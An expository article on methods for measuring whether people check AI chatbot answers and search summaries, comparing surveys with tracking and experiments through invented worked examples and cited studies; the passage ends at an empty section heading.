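# Measuring whether people check AI answers: what they say and what they do

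## Two ways of finding out whether people check AI answers

People who get an answer from an AI chatbot, or from the AI-written summary that Google often places above its search results, can accept it or check it. Checking means doing something to test whether the answer is correct, such as opening a cited page, asking a colleague who knows the subject, or redoing a calculation. Much of the literature calls this "verification". Researchers have two broad ways of finding out how often people check, which are asking them and recording what they do. The two methods often give different results, and the differences are hard to interpret without knowing how each method goes wrong.

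Research on whether people check online information predates chatbots. In their review *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, Metzger and Flanagin (2015) noted that web users reported verifying what they found only "rarely" to "occasionally", and mostly by whatever method took the least effort. But readers of search results could at least choose among the sources listed, whereas readers of an AI summary get a single piece of prose based on sources already chosen for them.

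AI answers have become more accurate, as Axios reported in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), but they still contain errors, and a polished answer still encourages people to assume that it is right. For AI summaries, the most useful current figure comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, collected the AI Overviews (Google's name for its summaries) that appeared, and split them into 98,020 individual claims. A language model then compared each claim with the text of the pages that the summary cited. Those pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. The cited pages did not mention the matter for 7.0% of all claims, and a cited page contradicted the claim for 2.7%. For the remaining unsupported claims, the cited pages conflicted with one another. The summaries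 averaged about 1.4 unsupported claims each, though 42% had none.

An unsupported claim may still be true, because a claim counts as unsupported whenever the cited pages do not contain it. The study also left out social media and video pages. If those pages backed every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. The rate depends heavily on what people ask. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, asked Google roughly 3,600 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. They attribute the difference partly to their harder questions (half had at least 31 words) and partly to a different automated judge. The health topic does not seem to explain it, because health summaries had the highest share of supported claims in Xu and colleagues' data, about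 95%. So 11% is a reasonable figure for the short, topical searches in Xu and colleagues' sample, but probably too low for long and complicated questions.

### Asking and recording

The usual way to ask people whether they check AI answers is a survey. *When Should I Trust This?*, a 2026 study of ways to show users how reliable a chatbot's answer is, had people rate how far they agreed that they often double-check AI responses. A survey is cheap, can reach thousands of people, and can cover checks made away from a screen. But it records only what people say about their behaviour afterwards, from memory.

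Recording what people do takes more forms than asking them. A platform log is a chatbot or search company's record of its users' questions, the system's replies and any clicks. Outsiders seldom see a complete log, but users can donate their own chat histories, as 52 people did for a study by Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026). *LLMs as Oracles* measured how often people ask AI to make personal judgments for them, not whether they check its answers. It also compared the donors' own estimates with their histories, and the estimates were too low.

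In browser tracking, participants install software that records the address of each page they visit across different sites, along with the time and length of the visit. Phone tracking records less detail. In the German panel that Cernat, Keusch and colleagues (2024) used for *Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys*, the software recorded which apps people opened but not what they did inside them.

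In an experiment, the researcher sets the task and often decides in advance which AI answers will be wrong. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. An experiment can also rely on what participants report. An earlier one had only asked participants whether they had used outside sources, yes or no. Yazan and colleagues considered such answers noisy, so they built their extension. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes a combination of the two methods, in which participants complete a fact-checking task and are immediately asked how much they verified.

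In a think-aloud session, the researcher watches someone work and asks them to voice their thoughts as they go. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) held these sessions over video calls with 16 academics, who each spent half an hour on a task from their own research. Such sessions can reveal why someone decided not to check an answer, which a log of page visits cannot, but 16 people are too few to reliably estimate the percentage of people who check.

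### One working day, counted twice

Suppose Marta, a payroll officer, gets 20 AI answers in a day: 14 from a chatbot, over five conversations, and six from summaries above her search results. She checks five of them. She opens a government page to confirm a tax threshold from the chatbot, and she opens a source cited under one of the summaries. She also asks a colleague about a holiday rule, reworks an overtime sum in a spreadsheet, and looks up another answer on her own phone. Of these checks, a tracking extension in her work browser records only the two page visits. That evening a researcher asks her what share of the day's AI answers she checked, and she says about half.

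Her claimed rate, how often she says she checks, is 50%. Her observed rate, how often the recording shows her checking, is 2 out of 20, or 10%. The reporting gap is the claimed rate minus the observed rate for the same people, acts and period, so hers is 40 percentage points. The gap can also be negative. For example, a programmer who tests all AI-written code out of habit may not think to mention it, and a log of the tests would then show more checking than the programmer claims.

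Both of Marta's rates are wrong. She checked 5 of 20 answers, or 25%, which we know only because the example is invented. In a real study, nobody knows the true rate, and both measured rates are estimates of it.

Even the 25% depends on what is being counted. Marta checked something during the day, so her rate is 100% if we count people. Her three chatbot checks were in two of the five conversations, so it is 40% if we count conversations. If each answer contained ten claims and each check tested one, she checked 5 of 200 claims, or 2.5%. All of these figures are accurate, so the same day could support both a headline that "most people check" and one that "people check almost nothing".

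If Marta knows about the extension, she may have opened the source because she felt watched, when she would normally have accepted the summary. Such a change in behaviour, caused by the measuring itself, is called reactivity. The record of that day is still accurate, but it is a poor guide to her other days. *Two Half-Truths Make a Whole?* (Jürgens, Stark and Magin, 2020), a study comparing people's reports of their media use with tracking data, lists reactivity among the possible errors of tracking. Because of reactivity, Visani Scozzi and colleagues told their participants at the outset only that the study concerned information-seeking with AI, and disclosed their interest in verification afterwards. Being asked about checking in a survey may also prompt someone to do more of it.

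### Why the two rates differ

Marta claimed ten checks and the extension recorded two, so there are eight answers to account for.

Marta forgot one check, the lookup on her phone, which on its own would have lowered her claim. People remember small, frequent acts badly, and Cernat and colleagues say that detailed questions about how often something happened are especially prone to this problem. Forgetting can also raise a claim. If Marta forgets the answers she accepted without thinking, the checked ones will make up a larger share of those she remembers.

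She also rounded her answer up by two because she wanted to appear careful to the researcher, and perhaps to herself. Survey methodologists call this social desirability bias. Admitting to unchecked answers is uncomfortable in payroll work, so the bias may be stronger for her than for someone who asks a chatbot for film recommendations.

Another four of Marta's ten were answers that she had read through and found sensible. She calls that checking, but the researcher meant comparing the answer with something outside it. Real respondents often use the word differently from researchers too, without misremembering what they did or trying to look good. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), the method of verification that students reported most consistently was manual reasoning, which may leave no trace that a researcher could observe.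 One interviewee in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) treated agreement between different AI responses as a form of checking. Researchers also differ on what counts, and Yazan and colleagues include a visit to a second AI system as verification. The reporting gap is defined as a comparison between what people say and what they do for the same acts, and using the word "check" in a question does not ensure that the acts are the same.

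The extension accounts for the remaining three. It ran in one browser on one computer, so it missed the phone, and no browser tracker, however complete, would have caught the colleague or the spreadsheet. Gaps of this kind are normal. Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering digital trace data biases*, studied commercial web-tracking panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy and found that more than 70% of participants went online through at least one device or browser that the panel did not track. People can also pause the software. The opposite error happens as well, when a record counts something that tested nothing: had Marta opened the government page only to download a form, the extension would have logged exactly the same visit. (The technical names for these two kinds of accuracy are sensitivity, for catching real checks, and specificity, for not counting false ones.)

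Forgetting lowered Marta's claim by one answer. Wanting to look careful raised it by two, and her broader meaning of "check" raised it by four. The extension also missed three checks, so the total gap between her claim and its count is −1 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 8 answers, or 40 percentage points.

Unlike the rest of that sum, the missed checks make the observed rate wrong rather than the claimed rate. If Marta had remembered perfectly, had no wish to impress anyone and used the researcher's definition of a check, she would have answered 25%. The extension would still have shown 10%, and a reader who trusted its record would wrongly conclude that she had overstated her checking by a factor of two and a half. A gap between the two rates therefore does not by itself show that people misreport. The rates can also match when people report inaccurately. If Marta had forgotten the same three checks that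 the extension missed, both rates would have been 10% instead of the correct 25%.

Early research on media use often made a similar mistake by treating tracking data as the gold standard and every difference as an error in the survey. Jürgens and colleagues called it an open question whether tracking can serve as a true baseline. Cernat and colleagues estimated the quality of both kinds of data on smartphone use without assuming that either was correct. The two correlated very weakly, and the tracking data were often, but not always, better than the survey answers. Bosch Jover and colleagues relied on a survey to find out what the trackers had missed.

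### Who uses the figures

Researchers sometimes base arguments on rates of checking without considering how those rates were measured. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites surveys of users and employees, which give claimed rates, to support the statement that users rarely verify AI output. Agnoli and colleagues say much the same about AI Overviews, but they cite a Pew Research Center study of clicks, which gives an observed rate. They recommend teaching people to check and holding Google to stricter standards. This recommendation may well be sound, but a click study misses readers who check by asking a doctor, and if many do, the lessons should cover different skills.

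The risk is more immediate for employers. A firm whose staff say they check most AI output may drop the second reader who used to catch errors. If staff check much less than they say, those errors will reach customers. A firm that relies on browser logs can underestimate how much its staff check, and so discipline people like Marta or pay for a review that repeats checks they have already done by phone and spreadsheet.

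Designers of AI products need to know how often people will use source links and reliability indicators. Suppose 11 of 100 claims in AI summaries are unsupported, and readers are equally likely to check any claim. If they check half of the claims, they will miss five or six of the unsupported ones, and if they check a tenth, they will miss about ten. A team that believes readers check half could reasonably decide that links are enough protection, while a team that believes they check a tenth would do better to work on making the summaries more accurate.

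Regulators also have to choose between claimed and observed rates of checking, and more is at stake for them. Xu and colleagues note that the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority are both examining AI Overviews, partly over publishers' losses, and argue that independent measurement is relevant to the evidence such bodies need. A regulator that accepts an inflated claimed rate may leave checking to readers who aren't doing it. If it instead relies on an observed rate that misses half of all checks, it could impose warnings and duties to correct apparent carelessness that is partly due to the tracking software's omissions.

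## Deciding what counts as a check

If a researcher also counted the four answers that Marta only read through and found sensible, her true rate would rise from 25% to 45%, and her claim of 50% would be nearly right. Researchers therefore have to decide which acts count as checks before collecting data. The table lists eleven candidates, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Act | Error it could catch | Trace it leaves |
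|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the answer is plausible | An absurdity, such as a wrong unit or an impossible size | None |
| Comparing it with what one knows | A conflict with something the user already knows | None |
| Asking a follow-up question | A gap or contradiction that appears when the chatbot elaborates | The question, in the chat history |
| Asking the chatbot whether it is sure | A slip that the same system gets right the second time | The question, in the chat history |
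| Hovering over a citation | A source of plainly the wrong kind | A pointer movement, if the platform records it |
| Opening the citation | A dead link or an invented source | A click and a page visit |
| Reading the cited passage | A claim that the source does not support | Time on the page, which can have other causes |
| Searching separately | An error in the cited source as well as in the answer | A search and page visits, outside the chatbot's own log |
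| Asking another AI | An error that the two systems do not share | A visit to the other service |
| Asking an expert | An error that takes specialist or local knowledge to see | Often none, sometimes an email |
| Testing the result | A failure in the cases tested | A program run or a spreadsheet, or nothing if done on paper |

The order assumes a factual answer and a user without special knowledge. An engineer who glances at a calculation and notices a force pointing the wrong way has checked it better than a novice who searches for ten minutes.

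### What the acts can and cannot catch

Judging whether an answer is plausible can be a person's only check, but it can also determine whether they do a stronger one. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* verified answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Someone with this habit never does a stronger check on an error that looks right. The habit seems common. The security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the US and UK for *AI chatbots* (2026), and 47.3% of the users said they do not question a response further if it sounds right.

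Checking for plausibility is also hard to measure. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 100 Boston University students how they verified AI answers, and sorted the replies into 14 kinds of checking. At the end of the semester, 30% of students said they solved the problem again themselves, 26% read through the AI's steps looking for errors, 16% used course materials and 14% searched online. Only 5% mentioned a sanity check, a routine look at things like units, magnitudes and directions. Students may not think to mention something so quick. Three language models did the first round of sorting, and they agreed less on sanity checks than on any other common kind of checking, with a score of 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

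A follow-up question tests an answer only if the user asks it for that purpose. "Does that apply to part-time staff too?" may be a test, or the user may just want to know. Geng and colleagues therefore counted follow-ups only when they served to expose errors or test the AI's understanding. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, made a similar distinction in a large collection of chatbot conversations. They labelled a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence, grounds or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?". They put replies that disputed the answer in a separate category, "challenging". A challenge can be the only sign in a chat log that the user has looked something up elsewhere.

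Asking the same chatbot again is a weak check because the chatbot may well repeat its mistake, but it can expose unstable answers. One student quoted in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reasoned that if the answer changes each time, the model is probably guessing.

Hovering over a citation and clicking on it are easy to treat as the same kind of check. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They called hovering over a reference "light inspection" and clicking on it "deep verification". With ChatGPT, the hover rate was about 22% and the click rate about 12%, so counting hovers instead of clicks nearly doubles the measured rate of checking. The term "deep verification" overstates what a click shows, because a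 student can click on a reference without reading the page.

Even checks that test the result vary in strength. Code can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing, yet in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of the scientists' accounts of how they validated AI-written code mentioned running it and seeing no errors. Only 22.5% mentioned examining the output, and 7.5% mentioned comparing it with a previous result.

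### Where surveys draw the line

In November 2025 the chatbot maker ChatOn published a press release headed *39% of Americans Verify AI-generated Information Using Google or Other Sources* (2025). The release lists this as one of three "usage habits", along with asking follow-up questions to double-check answers (48%) and rephrasing prompts to improve results (42%). The headline figure excludes follow-up questions, even though the release presents them as a way of checking. If the 39% and the 48% describe the same respondents, counting both habits as checks would raise the share who check from 39% to somewhere between 48% and 87%, depending on how many people do both.

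The release does not give the question's wording or the number of respondents, and refers readers to ChatOn's website for the full results. It is also unclear whose habits the survey describes, because the headline refers to Americans and the text refers to people using AI chatbots. BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* reported a rise, although the release describes a single survey and gives no earlier figure for comparison.

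F-Secure takes almost the opposite view of what counts as a check. Among users who check, 76.8% search online, 53.5% rely on their own knowledge, and one in five ask the same chatbot again. The company says that asking again is not independent verification, because both answers come from the same training data and are prone to the same failures. It also lists using AI to fact-check AI, which 35.3% of users had done, among its risky behaviours. ChatOn's survey could therefore count someone as careful for behaviour that F-Secure considers risky. F-Secure is right that agreement between two dependent sources proves little. But a second AI system that searches the web may find a page that the first one missed, so it seems better to count checks with AI separately, as Yazan and colleagues did in their browser-extension study, than to treat them as carelessness.

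Other researchers let respondents decide what counts as a check. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and daily chatbot users, and asked: "What kinds of outputs do you always verify?" Respondents could choose several options. They most often chose factual content (68.0%), followed by numbers (51.6%), work-related output (47.7%) and creative ideas (36.6%), while 8.5% said that they rarely verify. Pyae did not define verifying in this question or in the questionnaire's other item on the subject, "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it", with which 67.3% agreed. A respondent could honestly agree with that item whether they ask the chatbot if it is sure or open three government websites. Pyae asked separately about getting the chatbot to rephrase, shorten or improve its answer, and treats this as shaping the output rather than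 evaluating it.

The 68.0% in the "always verify" figures is a share of people, not a share of factual answers verified. Similarly, the 91.5% of people outside the 8.5% group don't necessarily check most of what they read, because they include anyone who always verifies numbers and accepts everything else.

Researchers can also decide what counts as a check after collecting the data. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, 46% of students' comments on how they spot AI errors described verification. Of these, 70% referred to other sources and 30% to the same model. A researcher who counted only checks against other sources would report 32% instead of 46%.

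### How AI changes the form of checking

Definitions of checking that worked for web search may not suit AI answers. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), of the Technion in Israel, compared the two by watching 30 adults research everyday scientific questions with Google and with Bing-Chat, a Microsoft chatbot (now called Copilot) that cited its sources. The participants first researched what to tell a friend who was thinking of buying an expensive juice detox kit. They then chose a second question from a list of ten, which included Ritalin for children and radiation from wireless routers. Half started with Google and half with the chatbot, and they switched the order for the second question. The researchers interviewed them afterward.

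On Google, all 30 participants consulted at least three sources. With the chatbot, half clicked on the sources it cited. These participants had looked for agreement between sources on Google, but now they wanted to know whether the chatbot had summarized its sources faithfully. The researchers call this "representation evaluation". It can reveal that the chatbot has misreported a page, but not that the page itself is wrong.

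Twelve participants judged the chatbot by the names of the sources it listed, which they could do without opening a page. Nobody asked the chatbot what expertise its sources had or why it had chosen them, even though an introductory session had covered questions of this kind. Of the 30 participants, 25 judged plausibility or drew on prior knowledge when using Google, and 27 did so with the chatbot. Both shares are far above the 5% of Boston students who mentioned sanity checks. The studies differ in their groups and categories, but also in their method, and an hour-long interview gives people time to describe what they do in their heads.

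On Google, people mostly had to open pages to get an answer, so their visits mixed finding with checking. The chatbot gave its answer first, so any visit to a source was an extra step. The drop from 30 people to 15 therefore does not mean that checking halved. A study that compares the two tools should record opening a cited page and running a separate search as different acts, and should not count the page that supplied the answer as a check on it.

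The sample limits how well these numbers generalize. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues collected their data in summer 2023, when most participants had little experience with AI chatbots, and the participants knew that someone was watching. The researchers claim to show that these strategies exist, but not how common they are.

### People, answers or claims

Marta's day showed how much a rate can change depending on what is counted. The right unit depends on the purpose of the study. An employer deciding how many staff to train needs the share of people who check. To learn how much AI output reaches customers unchecked, the employer needs the share of answers that are checked, and to estimate how many errors get through, the share of claims.

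Counting the people who check is easiest, but it gives the least information about how often they check. *Alignment Debt* (2025) classed respondents as verifiers if they reported cross-checking AI output with any external source, and measured the intensity of their checking by the number of different sources they used. By that measure, someone who once asked a colleague and once searched Google scores higher than someone who looks up every answer on Google.

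Counting answers requires a rule about which ones are eligible. Biswas and Lin began with 489,283 pairs, each made up of an AI answer and the user's next message. They kept the 368,644 in which the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these, or about 21.6% of all the pairs. The final answer in a conversation has no reply, so it isn't counted, although that may be when a user leaves to look something up. Rates also varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five eligible exchanges, the top tenth had rates of about 71% or more.

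Counting checks claim by claim gives the most information but takes the most work. Researchers who count whole answers record an answer as checked even if the user tested one of its claims and the error was in another.

### Attempting a check and catching an error

A check is an attempt. It still counts as a check if the answer was right all along, or if the answer was wrong and the user failed to notice. For many purposes what matters is the share of errors that people catch, which is the product of two other shares:

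share of wrong answers caught = share of wrong answers checked × share of those checks that reveal the error

If people check half of the wrong answers, and 60% of those checks reveal the error, they catch 30% of the wrong answers. Better links might lead people to check more of the wrong answers without making each check more likely to reveal the error. Calculating either rate requires knowing which answers were wrong. Experimenters can arrange to know this, but surveys and logs seldom include that information. Biswas and Lin state that their rate does not measure successful verification.

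The share of answers that people check can depend on whether the answers are right. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos and could ask an AI assistant for help. With short videos, 7.9% asked the assistant and then compared its answer with the video when the assistant was helpful, and 15.7% did so when it was deceptive. With long videos, the share rose less, from 9.9% to 13.8%. A rate measured on mostly correct answers may therefore underestimate how often people check wrong ones, though most people in this experiment left the wrong answers unchecked too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded whether participants clicked a link and whether they searched the web for each question, and it reported the results separately for correct and incorrect AI answers, so readers can see such differences.

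### One session under four definitions

Suppose Owen, who runs a bakery, asks a chatbot ten questions about opening a second shop. Four researchers code the same recording of his session, along with his own account of what he was thinking. They use these definitions:

- Any judgement: every deliberate attempt to judge the answer, including in his head. This is close to the approach of Geng and colleagues.
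- Question or source: a follow-up question meant to double-check the answer, or a look at another source. These are the two checking habits in the ChatOn release.
- Outside AI: a comparison with a page, a person or a test, but not with any AI system or with his own memory.
- Cited link: opening a link in the chatbot's answer, which is what the chatbot company could count from its clicks.

| Subject of the answer | What Owen did | Any judgement | Question or source | Outside AI | Cited link |
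|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rent as a share of sales | Found it plausible | Yes | No | No | No |
| Price of flour | Compared it with what he pays | Yes | No | No | No |
| Allergen labels | Asked the chatbot if it was sure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tax relief for small shops | Opened the cited page and read it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loan repayments | Redid the sum in a spreadsheet | Yes | No | Yes | No |
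| Staff breaks | Searched for the official rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fridge temperature | Asked a different chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A clause in the lease | Phoned a solicitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name for the shop | Accepted it | No | No | No | No |
| Text of an advert | Accepted it | No | No | No | No |
| Rate | | 80% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

All four researchers coded the session correctly. Their definitions also differ in more than strictness. The spreadsheet counts as a check under "Outside AI" but not under "Question or source", even though "Question or source" gives the higher rate. The rates also depend on which items are eligible. If the researchers left out the shop name and the advert because neither has a correct answer, the rates would rise to 100%, 62.5%, 50% and 12.5%.

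Suppose that two of the answers were wrong, the one about rent and the one about loan repayments. Owen accepted the rent answer because it sounded right and caught the loan error with his spreadsheet, so he caught half of the errors. Under "Question or source", the five answers he checked were all correct, and the spreadsheet check that caught the loan error does not count. The 50% under that definition is the share of answers he checked, and it matches the share of errors he caught only by coincidence.

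### A definition to fill in

A usable definition of a check also needs to specify a purpose and a time limit. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), observers used one code for people who left the AI tool to "verify, diagnose, or continue the work", so a count of departures would include people who had moved on to the next step. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 58.5% of respondents said they verified to make sure of the accuracy of information for themselves, while 39.8% did it to test how accurate the AI was. A study of whether people act on wrong answers might leave out checks made only to test the AI. The time limit matters because someone may read an answer on Monday and ask an expert on Thursday.

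A study can state its definition by filling in the brackets:

> A check is any of these acts: [list]. These similar acts do not count: [list]. The person must do it to [purpose], within [period] of receiving the answer. The unit is [people, answers or claims]. The rate is the share of eligible units with at least one check. A unit is eligible if [rule]. The method cannot record these checks: [list]. The researchers [know or do not know] which answers were wrong, and report [attempts only, or attempts and errors caught].

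For Owen's session under "Outside AI", the completed version would read:

An answer counts as checked if, before the session ends, the person opens and reads a web page, asks another person, or tests the result in order to find out whether the answer is correct. Judging plausibility, relying on memory and asking any AI system do not count. The rate is the share of eligible answers that were checked at least once. Every answer the chatbot gave during the session is eligible, whatever its subject. The method cannot record anything Owen did out of view and did not mention. The researchers know which answers were wrong, and they report both how many answers Owen checked (4 of 10) and how many errors he caught (1 of 2).

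## Writing survey questions about checking

A survey can collect poor answers even when it clearly defines a check. *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* (Schwarz, 1988) reviewed how people answer questions about behaviors such as drinking or eating out. People have to understand the question, recall cases, estimate a total or a rate, and fit the result to the options offered, and they can make errors at each step.

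A survey might ask "How often do you check AI answers?", with the options never, rarely, sometimes, often and always. Suppose Helen, an estate agent, got 100 AI answers in the past four weeks, 60 from a chatbot and 40 from summaries above her search results. She checked ten of the chatbot's answers and two of the summaries by comparing them with a web page, what another person said or the result of a test. The researcher hopes to learn that she checked 12% of the answers.

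### From the question to an answer

Helen doesn't think of search summaries as AI answers, so she leaves out 40 of the 100. She also counts 14 chatbot answers as checked, though she only read them through and found them sensible. Even with a perfect memory, she would now report 24 out of 60, or 40%.

People misread simpler questions than this. Schwarz describes a British survey by Belson that asked people whether they had "looked at" any copy of a newspaper in the past three months. Some took this to mean seeing it on a bookstall, and others reading it fairly fully. Respondents often took the three months to mean "recently". Belson concluded that people who find a question difficult tend to change it into an easier one.

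The answer options can also change what people take the question to mean. In another experiment, people reported how often they felt "really irritated". Those whose options ran from several times a day to less than once a week later gave milder examples of irritation than those whose options ran from several times a year to less than once every three months. Helen might likewise think of quick glances if the options are in checks per day, and of calls to a solicitor if they are in checks per year.

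Next, Helen has to recall what she did. Frequent, similar events blend together in memory, so she can't go through the four weeks and count. She remembers about ten answers, mostly from work, including a wrong tax threshold that she caught just before it reached a client. She checked six of these, which raises her rate to 60%.

People report more events when a question gives specific cues or covers a short period. Sudman and Schwarz asked people how often they had eaten dinner at a restaurant in the past three months, and the average answer was 20.5 times. People who answered separately for Chinese, Greek, Italian and other restaurants reported 26.0. Those asked only about the past month reported 13.7, far more than the seven to nine a month that the three-month answers imply. For questions about checking, it is risky to assume that the higher figure is more accurate, as researchers often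 do because people forget mundane events. People may also want to look careful, and a list of possible checks may suggest some that they never made.

Helen can't count the times she checked, so she estimates from a rule. She believes she checks everything she sends to a client, and client work is about half of what she does, so she answers 50%. Other people start from a norm. Someone asked how often they visit the dentist may start with the expected two visits a year and subtract a little. Such estimates tend to stay too close to the starting point.

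Beliefs about change can also distort an estimate. After a training course that had not improved their skills, participants remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time. An employer who trains staff to check AI answers, then asks whether they check more than they used to, could get a positive result even if the training had no effect.

Finally, Helen has to turn "about half" into one of the five words. Both "sometimes" and "often" fit, and she picks "often" because she thinks she checks more than her colleagues. The researcher cannot work back from "often" to 12%.

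### Vague words, numbers and periods

*The choice of response alternatives in COVID-19 social science surveys* describes a scene from the film *Annie Hall* in which both members of a couple say they sleep together three times a week, but he calls this "hardly ever" and she calls it "constantly". The paper also describes British research in which social classes that watched more television took vague phrases, such as "a little" or "quite a bit", to mean more hours. If checking works the same way, an auditor's "sometimes" could mean more checks than a film fan's "often". People also adjust these words to the group they think they are being compared with, according to research cited in *Examining the Meaning of Vague Quantifiers in Higher Education*.

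Respondents don't always agree on whether two phrases differ. In *Qualitative testing of potential modifications to the EQ-HWB-9 in the United Kingdom*, a study of a health questionnaire, 14 of 24 people thought "a little of the time" and "only occasionally" meant the same, and ten thought they did not.

Questions with numbered options get more accurate answers, but the answers are still often wrong. Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2020), in *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?*, tested ten questions on 49,934 Facebook users in 15 countries and compared the answers with the company's server logs. Answers to the two questions with numbered ranges had correlations of 0.40 and 0.42 with actual use, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlations were 0.23 to 0.26 for questions with subjective or relative options, such as "a lot" or "more than most people",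 and 0.24 to 0.29 for questions that asked people to type in a number. Even on the numbered question that the researchers recommend, 73% of people chose the wrong range, and people's confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

These people also overestimated the time they spent on Facebook and underestimated how often they visited it. Whether people overestimate or underestimate can therefore depend on the unit in the question, so we can't assume that they exaggerate every measure of checking equally.

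Researchers who use numbered ranges still have to choose them carefully. In a German study that Schwarz describes, 16.2% of people reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when that was the highest option, compared with 37.5% when the lowest option was up to two and a half hours. People seem to treat the middle of the list as typical and estimate their own behaviour from it. A pilot study with open answers can help find suitable ranges, but it may miss people with unusual habits.

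Helen's question also gave no period, so she could have answered for this week, for the past year or from her general idea of herself. Stating a period doesn't fully solve this. In *Exploring older people’s understanding of the QOL-ACC, a new preference-based quality-of-life measure*, four participants who were asked how they felt "today" averaged their feelings over a longer time. Short periods that begin with a memorable event, such as a public holiday, work better than ones that begin with a date.

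### Lists and statements

Many surveys list several kinds of checking and ask people to select all that apply. In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) compared such lists with questions that required a yes or no for each item. Students at Washington State University ticked an average of 4.1 items on the lists but said yes to an average of 5.0 on the yes-or-no questions. Students who answered the lists quickly also favoured items near the top. An empty box is hard to interpret because the item may not apply, or the person may be undecided or have missed it.

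The difference may depend partly on layout. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* reports no difference when both formats appeared as grids, but more selections when each item was a separate yes/no question. More selections are not necessarily more accurate, but a "no" is easier to interpret than an empty box.

Other surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement such as "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy". Someone who disagrees might check sometimes or never. Undecided people may also agree to avoid being disagreeable, a tendency called acquiescence. Smyth and colleagues looked for it by adding a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two of their yes/no questions. If undecided students had been saying yes, the new option should have reduced the number of yeses, but it did not. However, those questions were about sports teams and the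 campus, and it may be harder for people to deny being careful than to deny being a baseball fan.

### A survey in which almost everyone checks

*When Should I Trust This?*, published in October 2026, includes a survey that shows several of these problems. YouGov questioned 1,000 US adults in May 2025, all of whom used an AI system at least once a month. The survey asked how often they took each of seven steps to verify a response:

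- looking up more information online
- reviewing the AI's sources
- comparing several chatbots
- seeing what others had said online
- discussing the topic with a friend, colleague or relative
- discussing it with an expert
- asking the AI for a confidence rating

The answer options ran from never to always, with no time period specified. The researchers report that 94.7% of respondents said they verified responses some but not all of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did.

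They do not explain how they combined the seven answers. If "never" means never for all seven steps and "always" means always for all seven, then all but two of the 5⁷ = 78,125 possible sets of answers put a person in the middle group. That group would include someone who rarely mentions an answer to a friend and does nothing else, as well as someone who looks up every answer and reads every source but never asks for a confidence rating. Someone in the "always" group would have to consult an expert and several chatbots about every response, so some of the 14 may have just ticked the last column for every question. A different rule would change who belongs in each group, but the 94.7% would still not measure how many answers people check.

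The same respondents rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so 3 is the midpoint:

| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| I often double-check AI responses for accuracy | 3.41 |
| I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false | 3.12 |
| I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise | 3.10 |
| Fact-checking AI responses takes too much time | 2.92 |
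| I'm uncertain about how to verify the accuracy of AI responses | 2.70 |

The first statement describes a habit of checking, and the next two describe a habit of accepting answers. The averages were near 3, the middle option, but people disagreed a lot. The standard deviations, which measure how far the ratings spread, were about 1.2. They would be zero if everyone had chosen 3, and about 1.4 if equal numbers had chosen each option.

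The averages for the first two statements add up to 6.53, so respondents leaned towards agreeing with both. If the two statements are true opposites, a consistent person who gave one a 4 would give the other a 2, and the averages would add up to 6. A sample divided between people who check and people who don't, each answering consistently, could then be only part of the explanation.

Acquiescence could produce that lean, but so could honest answers to statements that are not quite opposites. "Double-check" may include reading an answer again, while "fact-check" suggests looking something up. Someone who often gets answers that look false could also truthfully agree with both statements. The correlation between the two ratings, which the researchers do not report, would help show how people answered. If it were strongly negative, most people would be agreeing with one statement and disagreeing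 with the other. If it were weak or positive, many would be agreeing or disagreeing with both.

The ratings don't contradict the 94.7% either, so the pattern doesn't show that people lied. A person who checks one answer in 20 verifies some of the time, and can also assume that answers are accurate unless proven otherwise.

### Responsibility is not frequency

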